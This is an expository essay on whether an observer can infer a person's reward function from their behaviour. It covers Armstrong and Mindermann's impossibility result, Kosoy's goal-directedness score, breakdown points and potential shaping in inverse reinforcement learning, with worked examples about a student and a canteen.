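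The usual answer is that physicists can often ignore the difference between theories that make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the 2018 paper, considers two such theories. No data will ever change the odds between them, but the odds don't matter in practice because either theory will do for making predictions. Two reward functions can be just as indistinguishable, but the choice between them matters because an assistant has to act on one of them.

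Kokotajlo responded that physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different. Under the law that just lists events, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have been safe. This is a fair point, since a bad division into laws and conditions can lead to a dangerous answer. But physicists can often create the situation in question, or a similar one, and see what happens. An observer who knows the whole policy already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the sign reversal fits all of that behaviour.

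Simplicity does seem to guide everyday judgements about motives. Kokotajlo imagined someone who gives a little money to the poor, conspicuously and without much thought about whether it does any good. Perhaps they care about the poor, and the small sums, the publicity and the carelessness each have a separate excuse. Or perhaps they want other people to think they care. The second explanation is much shorter, and many people would believe it for that reason. But those people would be choosing between two ordinary motives, having already assumed that the donor is trying to get what they want, and simplicity may work well once that assumption is made.

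### Charging for computing time

Some very short programs take an extremely long time to run. Kokotajlo described one that simulates an entire universe with simple laws until some creature in it writes out a person's policy, and then copies what the creature wrote. A prior that also penalises running time would exclude this program. The greedy pair also looks vulnerable to this penalty, because its planner has to run the person's policy once for every available action to find the one with a reward of 1.

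Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds the running time itself. The planner that ignores its reward input is as fast as the policy. For the greedy pair, they let the planner read the reward function's source code, so that it can recognise a reward of the form "1 for whatever this policy does", run the policy once and skip the search. The anti-greedy planner can do the same. They conclude in Proposition 10 that Proposition 7 still holds under both measures, but they only sketch the proof, and for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs it depends on planners being able to read source code.

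Other repairs also fail. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't help, because the planner that ignores its input can be paired with a reward of zero. Nor does limiting only the planner's complexity, because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the two to be similar in complexity excludes all three standard pairs but allows mixtures of them. For example, the student could ignore rewards while there is plenty of time left and be greedy once the deadline is close. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think that a reasonable pair would be simpler than such a mixture. They also remark that most such proposals they had heard came from a wish to escape the result rather than from a theory of planning.

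### Scoring a goal by how well the behaviour serves it

Another approach is to score each goal by how unlikely a randomly chosen policy is to serve it as well as the person's policy does. Suppose a shopper picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large, varied basket of produce. "Take red things" is a short description of a goal, and few random selections would meet it so well. "Take an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" also fits perfectly, but it only lists what the shopper did. A penalty for complicated goals favours the shorter description.

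Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has developed this idea in most detail. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, part of her research programme, defines an agent's intelligence by comparing its policy with a baseline mixture of other policies, and suggests a simplicity prior as the baseline. To infer what the agent wants, one subtracts the complexity of the goal. In simplified form, with $\xi$ for the baseline,

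$$\text{score}(R)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\!\big[V_R^{\pi'}\ge V_R^{\pi}\big]-K(R),$$

and the probability of each reward function is proportional to $2^{\text{score}}$.

A hypothetical classmate of the student is punctual and makes a thousand two-way choices about when to work. The complexity figures below are invented, and all of them include a penalty for computing time. The classmate's policy has a complexity of 100 bits.

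| Reward function | Baseline probability of doing at least as well | Cost in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand work in on time | $2^{-60}$ | 20 | 40 |
| Zero for everything (planner that ignores the reward) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 for whatever the classmate did (greedy) | $2^{-100}$ | 100 | 0 |
| −1 for whatever the classmate did (anti-greedy) | 1 | 100 | −100 |
| Hand work in late (sign reversal of the top row) | About 1 | 20 | About −20 |

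The sensible goal scores higher than all three degenerate ones, and its sign reversal scores badly. The reversals lose because the score has a built-in assumption that people serve their goals better than chance. If a person reliably did the opposite of what they wanted, the wrong goal would score highly. The assumption is reasonable for most people, but it is an assumption about the planner and does not follow from a preference for simplicity.

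The greedy reward loses for a different reason, which depends on the baseline. Under a simplicity prior, matching the classmate's exact policy by chance is about as unlikely as the policy is complex, and the penalty for the reward's complexity cancels this out. If the baseline gave every policy equal weight, the chance of matching all thousand choices would be $2^{-1000}$. The greedy reward would then score 900 and easily beat any goal that many different policies could serve. A reader raised this problem in response to an outline of Kosoy's method, pointing out that with enough choices, the highest-scoring goal might be to act exactly like a copy of one's own brain.

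The penalty for computing time is just as important. Without it, the baseline would give good policies a probability of at least about $2^{-K(R)}$, because a program that searches through every policy and picks the best one for $R$ is only slightly longer than $R$ itself. No goal could then score more than a small constant. Kosoy noticed this and penalised time and memory as well as length, so a goal can score highly if it is easy to check but hard to achieve, like a school timetable with no clashes. She later found a version that works without limits on computing, because no program can compute the best possible policy in her setting.

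The difficulty hasn't gone away entirely. According to a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, Kosoy's overview of her programme, some strongly goal-directed programs might score low on a newer version of the measure because explicit search algorithms are so simple.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes another measure, which handles the degenerate pairs differently. It adapts a framework from inverse reinforcement learning that is closely related to noisy rationality. For each level of success that a policy could achieve at a given goal, the method finds the most random policy that achieves it. A system is goal-directed to the extent that one of these policies predicts its behaviour.

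The zero reward scores badly on this measure. Every policy is equally successful under it, so the most random one chooses purely by chance and predicts nothing about the classmate. But the greedy reward predicts every choice and gets the highest possible score. Sign reversals score exactly the same as the originals, because the policies that achieve the most under $R$ achieve the least under $-R$, and the definition includes every level of success. The measure therefore excludes only one of the three degenerate pairs. MacDermott and colleagues designed it to show how strongly a system pursues a goal, so this isn't a flaw. They also let the user supply a limited class of possible goals. To infer what a person wants, the user would have to choose a class that left out the greedy reward and the reversals, and they couldn't learn from behaviour which goals to leave out.

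Kosoy's score excludes all three pairs but gives the wrong result for the original student, who finishes a week late. "Finish two weeks early" and "finish a week late" are about equally complicated goals. The student's behaviour meets the second exactly and misses the first by three weeks, so the score favours the explanation that the student wanted to be late. A fuller version of Kosoy's definition also lets the observer attribute false beliefs to a person, such as the belief that the paper would take two weeks, but each such belief adds bits to the explanation. So, other things being equal, a person with a consistent bias will look like a competent person with a different goal.

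*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests why Kosoy finds this acceptable. It treats human irrationality as some combination of limited computing power or information, errors that disappear in the limit, and random noise, rather than as a basic fact about what people want. Its reason is that people recognise their own irrational behaviour and change it once they learn about it, unless the matter is too trivial to bother with. The observer could test this on the student by telling them that papers like this take five weeks and seeing whether they start the next one earlier. If they do, the planning fallacy looks like the better explanation. But the observer has then assumed that people's choices after they learn about a mistake are a better guide to what they want than their earlier choices.

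## Restricting the planner one step at a time

Kosoy's score can reject sign reversals only under the assumption that people serve their goals better than chance. Armstrong and Mindermann also expected such assumptions to be necessary. They consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption and simplicity too weak, and end their paper by pointing to the large space between the two. One way to explore that space is to add assumptions about the planner one at a time and work out which reward functions each leaves in the identified set.

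### Robustness analysis

Robustness analysis means changing one idealising assumption of a model to see whether its conclusion still holds. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended it for a field in which every usable model leaves out something important. He advised biologists to treat the same problem with several models that share a core assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models agree, their shared result, which he called a robust theorem, probably doesn't depend on the simplifications. As an example of a fragile result, he noted that the standard equation for population growth implies that a high rate of increase leads to a smaller average population, but adding a term for deaths from an outside predator can reverse this.

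Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005) illustrates the method with models of predators and prey. In the simplest model, both populations rise and fall forever, and a pesticide that kills both species increases the proportion of prey. If the model also limits how many prey the habitat can support, the endless cycles disappear but the pesticide's effect remains.

The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement between models guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is known to be true. Weisberg answered that a robust theorem is conditional: if a system has a certain structure, then, other things being equal, the result follows. Someone still has to check that the real system has that structure. In *Robust!*, Houkes and Vaesen (2012) warn that the method may have little or no value for evaluating models.

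Orzack and Sober's objection matters less for an impossibility result. Finding one narrower class of planners for which the observer can recover the reward is enough to show that the impossibility depends on allowing every planner, even if that class doesn't describe real people. But recovering a real person's reward requires knowing that the person's planner belongs to the class, at least approximately.

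Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result has three premises:

- Any function from reward functions to policies counts as a possible planner.
- The person's behaviour is the only evidence.
- Success means finding a unique reward function or guaranteeing low regret in the worst case.

Their assumption that the observer knows the policy perfectly differs in kind because it makes the observer's task easier.

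Economists have experience of relaxing the last premise. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) reports that for most of the twentieth century they treated identification as all or nothing and adopted whatever assumptions gave a single answer. Research on partial identification starts with weak assumptions that most people would accept and reports the range of answers they allow. It then examines how much each stronger assumption narrows the range. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. He also rejects using Occam's razor to pick one candidate from the range, since he knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

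### Two choices between three options

Suppose a person often eats in a canteen that serves two of three dishes, A, B and C, each day. The person picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 88 per cent of the time. The observer has never seen a choice between A and C.

It is easier to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one choice divided by the probability of the other. These are $\ln(0.73/0.27)\approx1$ for A over B and $\ln(0.88/0.12)\approx2$ for B over C. Suppose the log-odds of choosing dish $i$ over dish $j$ have two parts:

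$$\ln\frac{P(i\text{ over }j)}{P(j\text{ over }i)}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,(R_i-R_j).$$

The term $\eta_{ij}$ is a fixed pull towards one dish regardless of what the person wants, perhaps because that dish comes first on the counter. The multiplier $\beta_{ij}$ measures how strongly the difference in reward affects the choice. If every $\eta_{ij}$ is zero and $\beta_{ij}$ has the same positive value for every pair, the formula reduces to noisy rationality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses the general form to model people who compare options with limited attention.

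| Assumption about the planner | What the two choices fix | Prediction for A over C |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None |
| No pulls, one $\beta$ of unknown sign | The ranking is A, B, C or C, B, A, and the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B | 95% |
| No pulls, a positive $\beta$ that can vary by pair | The ranking is A, B, C | More than 50% |
| No pulls, one positive $\beta$ | The ranking is A, B, C, and the second gap is twice the first | 95% |
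| No pulls, $\beta=1$ | The gaps are 1 and 2 | 95% |
| Pulls of any size, $\beta=1$ | Nothing | None |
| Pulls of size at most $b$, $\beta=1$ | The first gap is within $b$ of 1 and the second within $b$ of 2 | Log-odds within $3b$ of 3 |

Assuming that $\beta$ is positive determines the ranking of the options, and assuming that it is the same for every pair determines the ratios of the gaps in reward. If $\beta$ can vary between pairs, the same choices could come from a person who likes A only slightly more than B but notices the difference easily, or from one who likes A far more but hardly notices.

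The ranking is enough for an assistant that has to order one of the three dishes, since A is best under every remaining reward function. It isn't enough for choosing between B for certain and a gamble between A and C, because that choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps in reward. If the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, then B lies two-thirds of the way from C to A, and the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of getting A is above two-thirds.

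Learning the exact value of $\beta$ doesn't help with either decision, because halving $\beta$ and doubling every reward leaves the person's choices unchanged. The value does matter when the assistant has to choose one dish for two people. Both might pick A over B 73 per cent of the time, but if one has a $\beta$ of 1 and a reward gap of 1 between the dishes, and the other has a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a gap of 10, the second person has ten times as much at stake.

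The 95 per cent prediction comes from adding the two log-odds, which gives 3, or a probability of about 0.95. The observer can test it by offering A and C together. If the person picks A only 80 per cent of the time, no single $\beta$ without pulls can account for all three choices, though a $\beta$ that varies by pair still can. Xing found that the log-odds in votes between pairs of chatbots failed a test of this kind by more than chance would explain.

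Passing the test would not confirm the assumption. A negative $\beta$ also predicts 95 per cent, so the test cannot determine the sign of $\beta$. It cannot rule out pulls either, because the person might like all three dishes equally and choose entirely from habit, with a pull of 1 towards A over B, 2 towards B over C and 3 towards A over C.

Pulls of any size make the observer as ignorant as the original theorem does, even when $\beta$ is known. For any rewards the observer cares to propose, the pull

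$$\eta_{ij}=\ell_{ij}-\beta\,(R_i-R_j)$$

reproduces the observed log-odds $\ell_{ij}$ exactly. To reverse the ranking with $\beta=1$, for example, the observer can make B better than A by 1 and C better than B by 2, and add pulls of 2 and 4. So an assumption can look very restrictive, giving an exact formula and an exact $\beta$, and still leave every reward function in the identified set.

### Breakdown points

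It would be unrealistic to assume that people feel no pulls at all, but it may be reasonable to limit their size. If no pull exceeds $b$ in either direction and $\beta$ is 1, then

$$1-b\;\le\;R_A-R_B\;\le\;1+b.$$

As long as $b$ is below 1, the lower limit is positive and A must be better than B. Once $b$ reaches 1, the person may be indifferent, because a pull of 1 makes an indifferent person choose A 73 per cent of the time. So 1 is the breakdown point of the conclusion that A is better than B, which is the smallest violation of an assumption at which the conclusion no longer holds. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026), a paper on a common method for estimating the effects of policies, defines the idea in the same way.

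Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, trace the breakdown point to work by Joel Horowitz and Manski in 1995. They start with a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that support it, whereas researchers usually start with assumptions and see what follows. The observer of the canteen can therefore report the breakdown point without deciding how strong pulls are. Readers who doubt that a pull could turn indifference into a 73 per cent preference can accept that A is better, and other readers can suspend judgement.

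Different conclusions from the same choices have different breakdown points. The conclusion that B is better than C holds until $b$ reaches 2. To compare A with C, the observer has to add the two gaps, which also adds the two possible pulls. The lower limit on the gap between A and C is therefore $3-2b$, and the conclusion that A is better than C fails when $b$ reaches 1.5. So if $b$ is 1.2, the observer knows that C is the worst dish but not which of the other two is best. A direct choice between A and C is subject to only one pull, so if the observer saw the person pick A over C 95 per cent of the time, the breakdown point for that comparison would rise from 1.5 to 3. The breakdown point for A against B would stay at 1.

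When the observer relaxes two assumptions at once, a curve replaces the single point. Masten and Poirier call it a breakdown frontier. Suppose that $\beta$ is positive but may be up to $k$ times larger for one pair than for the other. Before any direct choice between A and C, the worst case for the conclusion that A beats C has pulls of size $b$ towards A over B and towards B over C, with the larger $\beta$ on the second pair. With $b$ between 1 and 2, A is then worse than B by $(b-1)/\beta_{AB}$, while B is better than C by $(2-b)/(k\beta_{AB})$. A remains better than C as long as

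$$b<\frac{k+2}{k+1}.$$

This gives 1.5 when $\beta$ is the same for both pairs and about 1.33 when it can differ by a factor of two. The value approaches 1 as the allowed difference grows. An observer who is less sure that $\beta$ is constant therefore has to be more sure that pulls are small.

Masten and Poirier apply the method to the effect of having been a child soldier on later wages, using a survey of young people in northern Uganda. One of their two main assumptions is that recruitment was as good as random. Some weak conclusions survived when they relaxed both assumptions. Some stronger ones were fairly robust when they relaxed only the other assumption, but not necessarily when they relaxed the one about recruitment.

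A breakdown point marks where certainty ends, but it doesn't measure how bad a mistake could be just beyond it. With $b$ at 1.2, B could be better than A by at most 0.2, while A could be better than B by as much as 2.2. For such cases, Manski favours the minimax-regret rule, which picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the assistant has to order a single dish, the rule picks A, whose maximum regret is 0.2.

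### Assuming only that people do fairly well

Some observers may not want to commit to a formula for choices at all. They could assume instead that whatever people want, they get fairly close to the most they could achieve. Shah and colleagues built one of their learning methods on a related assumption. In the language of planners, the observer allows every planner whose regret is at most $\varepsilon$ for every reward function, measured from the starting state. The identified set is then

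$$\mathcal{I}(\pi)=\{R:\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

This is easy to check in both directions. If an allowed planner turns $R$ into $\pi$, then $\pi$ has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under $R$, by assumption. Conversely, suppose $\pi$ has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under some $R$. A planner that outputs $\pi$ for that $R$ and behaves optimally for every other reward function satisfies the assumption, so $R$ belongs in the set. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines a more general version in which the observer may also know a lower bound on the person's regret.

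The assumption excludes most sign reversals. As the proof of the half-regret bound showed, a policy's regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ add up to $D$, the difference between the most and the least that any policy can earn under $R$. If $R$ and $-R$ are both in the identified set, each regret is at most $\varepsilon$, so $D$ is at most $2\varepsilon$. Both can therefore be in the set only if the person's choice of policy makes little difference to the reward earned.

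There are many such reward functions, however, because multiplying any reward function by a small enough number brings its regret below $\varepsilon$. The limit is meaningful only if the scale of the rewards is fixed. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, 2026) require rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. Constant rewards still fit every policy perfectly on that scale, so Kim and colleagues need other ways to choose among the remaining reward functions. Setting $D$ to 1 would exclude constant rewards, including the zero reward, but only by assumption, as in Amin and Singh's work.

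A reward function that rewards whatever the person did also remains possible. If the person always takes the same action in a given state, this function gives them the maximum reward at every step, so their regret is zero and no choice of $\varepsilon$ or scale will rule out this reward function. To exclude it, the observer has to restrict the reward function itself, for example by assuming that the student cares when the paper is finished but not which evenings they spend writing.

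The assumption also doesn't determine which option is better in the canteen example. Suppose the observer assumes that the person loses at most 0.27 on average when choosing between A and B. If A is better by some amount $g$, the person makes the wrong choice 27 per cent of the time and loses $0.27g$ on average, so $g$ can be at most 1. If B is better by $g$, they lose $0.73g$ on average, so $g$ can be at most about 0.37. The identified set therefore runs from A being better by 1 to B being better by about 0.37, and includes indifference. Noisy rationality with an unknown positive $\beta$ would have implied that A is better.

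It can be even less helpful for someone with a large, consistent bias. In the earlier example, the student earned 0.3 by starting four weeks ahead, but would have earned 1 by starting seven weeks ahead. Suppose their worst option would have earned 0, so $D$ is 1. Their regret is then 0.7 under their true reward function and 0.3 under its opposite. An observer who assumes a regret of at most 0.5 would rule out the true reward function and keep the opposite one. With $D$ fixed at 1, a limit below one half always rules out a reward function or its opposite (or both), but it keeps the true one only if the person's actual regret is within the limit.

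Watching more people can shrink the set of possible reward functions if they all want the same thing. Kim and colleagues assign each demonstrator a maximum regret and keep only the reward functions that satisfy every limit. If an apprentice does a job differently from the others, and the observer knows that the apprentice loses very little by it, the observer can rule out any reward function that makes the apprentice's way much worse. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) likewise shows that imperfect experts can shrink the set considerably. Kim and colleagues prove that a varied enough group can narrow it to the reward functions under which the truly best policy is optimal, or nearly so, even if nobody in the group comes close to that policy. But someone has to supply a correct limit for each demonstrator, because it can't be inferred from behaviour.

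### Four grades of failure

An observer who can't find a unique reward function may have failed badly or hardly at all. We can divide this failure into four levels by which reward functions remain possible. The canteen example gives a rough idea of how badly an assistant that always orders A could do at each level.

| Grade of failure | What remains possible | Assumption in the canteen | Largest possible loss from ordering A |
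|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Every reward function | Any planner, or pulls of any size | As much as the scale of rewards allows |
| Sign | A reward function and its opposite | $\beta$ is 1 or −1, no pulls | 3 |
| Trade-off between bias and preference | A stronger bias with a weaker or opposite preference, or the reverse | $\beta=1$, pulls of size at most 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Harmless | Changes that don't affect the decision, such as a new baseline | $\beta=1$, no pulls | 0 |

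Weak assumptions about people are enough to rule out total failure and failure of sign. Few would dispute, for example, that people usually choose a better dish more often than a worse one, or that the order of the dishes on the counter has a limited effect. The trade-off between bias and preference is harder to remove because the observer needs to know how large the bias can be.

What we can conclude about the student depends on that limit. The student started four weeks before the deadline on a paper that took five. If they may have underestimated the work by up to $u$ weeks, they were aiming to finish between $1-u$ weeks and one week after the deadline. With a limit of half a week, they must have been content to finish at least half a week late. With a limit of one week, they may have been aiming for the deadline itself, so one week is the breakdown point of the conclusion that they didn't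 mind being late.

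## Assuming people are rational apart from noise

Noisy rationality removes the trade-off between bias and preference by assuming that people have no consistent biases. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning rely on it, and so do economists who study dynamic discrete choice, meaning sequences of choices in which each one affects what comes later. It is the strongest structural prior in common use. (A structural prior is a restriction on planners and rewards that the observer adopts before seeing any behaviour.)

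For one-off choices, such as the dishes in the canteen, assuming noisy rationality with a known $\beta$ was enough to determine every difference in reward between the options. The same assumption determines much less about the reward when choices affect what happens later.

### From choice frequencies to long-run value

Suppose the student has a nearly complete paper on the evening before the deadline. Writing finishes it 80 per cent of the time, and resting never does. Over many such evenings, the student writes 73 per cent of the time. Set $\beta$ to 1, which only fixes the unit of reward, and ignore discounting overnight. The observer can then run the choice formula backwards:

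$$\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

Economists call this Hotz–Miller inversion, after the two economists who introduced it in 1993. Here it gives $\ln(0.73/0.27)\approx1$, so writing has a total value about 1 higher than resting, including later rewards.

The formula gives differences in long-run value, never its level. Values of 1 and 0 produce the same choices as values of 101 and 100. The level measures how good it is to be in that state at all, and an observer who doesn't know it can't tell why the person chooses actions that lead there. Let $w$ be how much more the student enjoys writing than resting, and $g$ how much better a finished paper is than an unfinished one. All the observer knows is that

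$$w+0.8\,g=1.$$

The student may enjoy writing ($w=1$) and not care about finishing ($g=0$), or they may dislike writing ($w=-3$) and care a lot about finishing ($g=5$).

There are two common ways to model how a noisily rational person values the future. The formula for $Q$ given earlier assumes that they expect to take the best action from then on, so the value of reaching a state is the maximum of $Q$ there. Economists replace the maximum with

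$$V(s)=\ln\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)\big).$$

This is the average value of reaching $s$ for someone who will discover their hidden reasons on arrival and then choose the best action. The usual derivation in machine learning assumes instead that the person gets a bonus for varied behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two derivations lead to the same behaviour over whole sequences of choices. The formulas below use the economists' version, but the reward is equally ambiguous under either.

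### More unknowns than data

In the earlier problem with ten states and three actions, the policy supplied twenty independent numbers. Against these, Rawat and Rust set everything the person's behaviour depends on: the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to. Their formula for the number of unknowns is

$$1+|S|(|A|-1)+|S|^2|A|,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. This comes to $1+20+300=321$. The formula includes only twenty of the thirty rewards, as though one in each state were already known, and it includes all 300 transition probabilities even though each group of ten must add up to 1. Correcting for both gives 301. On either count, the observer has far too few equations.

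Most of the unknowns are beliefs, and economists usually eliminate them by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the person's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the observer can measure. They also tend to fix the discount factor in advance. These are strong assumptions about the planner, but if they hold, the shortfall is only ten numbers, one per state.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping describes exactly what those ten numbers can do. Choose any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

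$$R_h(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')-h(s).$$

It works like a deposit that the person receives on arriving in a state and hands back on leaving it. Substituting $R_h$ into the formulas for $Q$ and $V$ shows that every action in state $s$ loses the same amount of long-run value:

$$Q_h(s,a)=Q(s,a)-h(s).$$

The differences between actions don't change, so neither does the behaviour.

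The converse is also true. If two reward functions produce the same policy, their values of $Q$ can differ only by some amount $h(s)$ in each state, and so can their values of $V$. The reward equals $Q$ minus the discounted value of the next state, so the two reward functions must differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work in economics and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). So when the observer knows the person's beliefs and discounting, the only ambiguities left are potential shaping and the unit of reward.

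In the student example, suppose $w=-3$, $g=5$, and $h$ is 5 for a finished paper and 0 otherwise. The reward for finishing falls from 5 to 0. Writing leads to a finished paper 80 per cent of the time, so its reward rises by 4, from −3 to 1. Instead of a student who dislikes writing but wants the paper done, the new reward describes one who likes writing and doesn't care whether it gets done.

### A perfect fit that predicts badly

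Rawat and Rust give a recipe for a reward function that always fits:

$$\hat R(s,a)=\ln\pi(a\mid s).$$

The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For the student, it is −0.31 for writing and −1.31 for resting. It is 0 whether the paper ends up finished or unfinished, because the student has no choices left by then and the only possible "action" has probability 1.

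This works because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. If $V$ is 0 in every future state, $Q$ equals $\ln\pi$, so $V$ in the current state is $\ln 1 = 0$. The assumption is therefore consistent, and the choice formula returns the observed policy. $\hat R$ belongs to the shaping family, with $h$ equal to the person's true $V$, and its reward for an action accounts for all of that action's consequences.

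Suppose the student now has a harder paper, which an evening's writing finishes only 40 per cent of the time. If they dislike writing but want to finish, the advantage of writing is $-3+0.4\times5=-1$, and they will write on 27 per cent of evenings. $\hat R$ still predicts 73 per cent, an error that no amount of data from the original evenings would have revealed.

$\hat R$ closely resembles the greedy pair, which rewards the person for whatever they did. Assuming a positive $\beta$ rules out sign reversals, but even the strongest of the usual assumptions doesn't rule out this degenerate explanation. It can also arise in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a standard method searches over rewards of this form, the result is equivalent to fitting the choice frequencies directly. An observer who puts no limits on the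 reward function may therefore only be imitating the person's behaviour.

Machine learning researchers know shaping as a harmless change that preserves the best policy in every environment, but it causes trouble when the reward can depend only on the state and action. Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the state the person actually reaches. The shaped reward can then give the student 5 for writing only on evenings when the writing finishes the paper, so the student receives it less often if success becomes rarer. A reward that depends only on the state and action has to use the average, which is 4, and that average is no longer correct once the chance of success has halved.

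Letting the reward depend on the outcome doesn't solve the observer's problem. A payment of 5 for success and nothing for failure produces the same behaviour on the original evenings as a payment of 4 either way. Skalse and colleagues call shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same $S'$-redistribution.

### What removes the remaining ambiguity

Economists' usual remedy is an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward the observer already knows. Suppose that reward is 0 and write $a_s$ for the anchor in state $s$. Its long-run value then comes entirely from the states it leads to. By the choice formula, it also equals $V(s)+\ln\pi(a_s\mid s)$. Setting the two equal gives

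$$V(s)=-\ln\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

With ten states, this gives ten linear equations in ten unknowns, and Kang shows that they have a unique solution. Once the observer knows $V$, they can compute every $Q$ and every reward. Intuitively, the more rarely a person takes the anchor, the better their alternatives must be.

A good anchor needs a justification. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. A reader who quits gets nothing more from the story and has no further decisions to make about it, so a reward of zero for quitting is plausible. The researchers could then separate how much readers enjoyed an episode from how much they wanted to know what came next.

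Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that the anchor doesn't limit the behaviour the model can fit, but this also means that no behaviour in the original environment can reveal a wrong anchor. For the student, the anchors are the rewards for resting, for a finished paper and for an unfinished one. If the observer sets all three to zero for convenience, they will infer that the student enjoys writing and make the wrong prediction for the harder paper. Rawat and Rust's warning therefore applies whenever the observer wants to interpret the reward or predict behaviour after the consequences of actions change.

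*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that it is enough for the observer to know the average reward of some reference policy in each state, without knowing the reward of any single action. The observer could get this average from a separate dataset that records rewards. Those records would be direct evidence about what people want, which their choices alone can't supply.

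Another remedy is to restrict the form of the reward. An economist might assume it is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as the price and length of a journey, which leaves only a few weights to estimate. Some machine learning methods assume people care only about which state they are in. For the student, this means writing and resting are equally pleasant, so $w=0$ and $g=1.25$. This answer is unique, but it is wrong if the student dislikes writing. It predicts 62 per cent for the harder paper, when the correct figure is 27.

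Even if people care only about states, an observer can infer which states they like from their choices only if their actions affect which state comes next. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind the ant that learned to crawl, tries to separate reward from potential by training a classifier to tell expert behaviour from the machine's own. Kang finds that it is guaranteed to recover the reward only if the reward depends on states alone, the outcomes of actions are certain, the states are suitably connected and training reaches an exact equilibrium. Without the argument that relies on these conditions, successful training is guaranteed to recover only the logarithm of the choice probabilities, which the observer already had from the choice frequencies.

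A second environment is the most attractive remedy, because it supplies evidence instead of an assumption about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove, as Rawat and Rust report, that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identify the reward up to a constant. In the student's case, the easier and harder papers give

$$w+0.8\,g=1,\qquad w+0.4\,g=-1.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $g=5$, and then $w=-3$. The student who enjoys writing for its own sake would have kept writing 73 per cent of the time on the harder paper, so the behaviour observed there rules out that explanation.

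Because the observer now assumes a particular planner, extra environments help, which they could not do when any planner was possible. The calculation also depends on the student knowing that the chance of success has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent.

The two environments have to differ enough for the difference to show up in the data. Suppose each estimate of the log-odds may be off by 0.1. The estimate of $g$ could then be off by 0.5 if the chances are 80 and 40 per cent, but by 10, twice the true value, if they are 80 and 78 per cent. Rawat and Rust cite a similar 2024 result, in which how large the error in the reward can be depends on how similar the environments are.

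### Predictions that do not depend on the missing part

The observer may not need to remove the ambiguity if every reward function that fits the choices gives the same answer, which is the test Skalse and colleagues proposed. They also prove that ambiguity carries over to anything computed from an ambiguous object. A cleverer algorithm using the same choice frequencies therefore can't recover information they lack.

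Van der Laan and colleagues show how much passes this test under noisy rationality. In a given environment, shaping changes the total value of every policy by the same amount, so the change cancels when the observer compares two policies. The observer can therefore use $\ln\pi$ in place of the true reward for these comparisons. For the original paper, always writing is worth 1 more than always resting, whether the student likes writing or only wants to finish.

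The stand-in also predicts what people will do if an option disappears. Suppose a woman spends half her evenings at a café and half at home. At the café she orders cake half the time and soup half the time, and then the café stops selling cake. With $\ln\pi$ as the reward, the value of being at the café falls from $\ln1$ to $\ln0.5$. This halves the odds of her going, from 1:1 to 1:2, so she will go on a third of evenings. Every reward function that fits her earlier behaviour gives the same prediction, so the observer doesn't need to know how much she likes cake.

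The prediction depends on how she values the future. In the economists' version, a menu with two equally good dishes is better than a menu with one, because she may fancy either on the day. If she instead expects to take the best action, ignoring her own noise, losing one of the two dishes makes no difference to her, and she will still go half the time. Both versions fit her original behaviour perfectly, so even if every reward that fits under one planner gives the same prediction, another planner can give a different one.

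| What the observer wants to know | Do all the rewards that fit agree? |
|---|---|
| The best policy in the same environment | Yes |
| How much better one policy is than another in the same environment | Yes |
| What the person will do if an option disappears | Yes |
| What the person will do if actions have new consequences | Not in general |
| How two policies compare under a different discount factor | Not in general |
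| How good it is for the person to be in a particular state | No |

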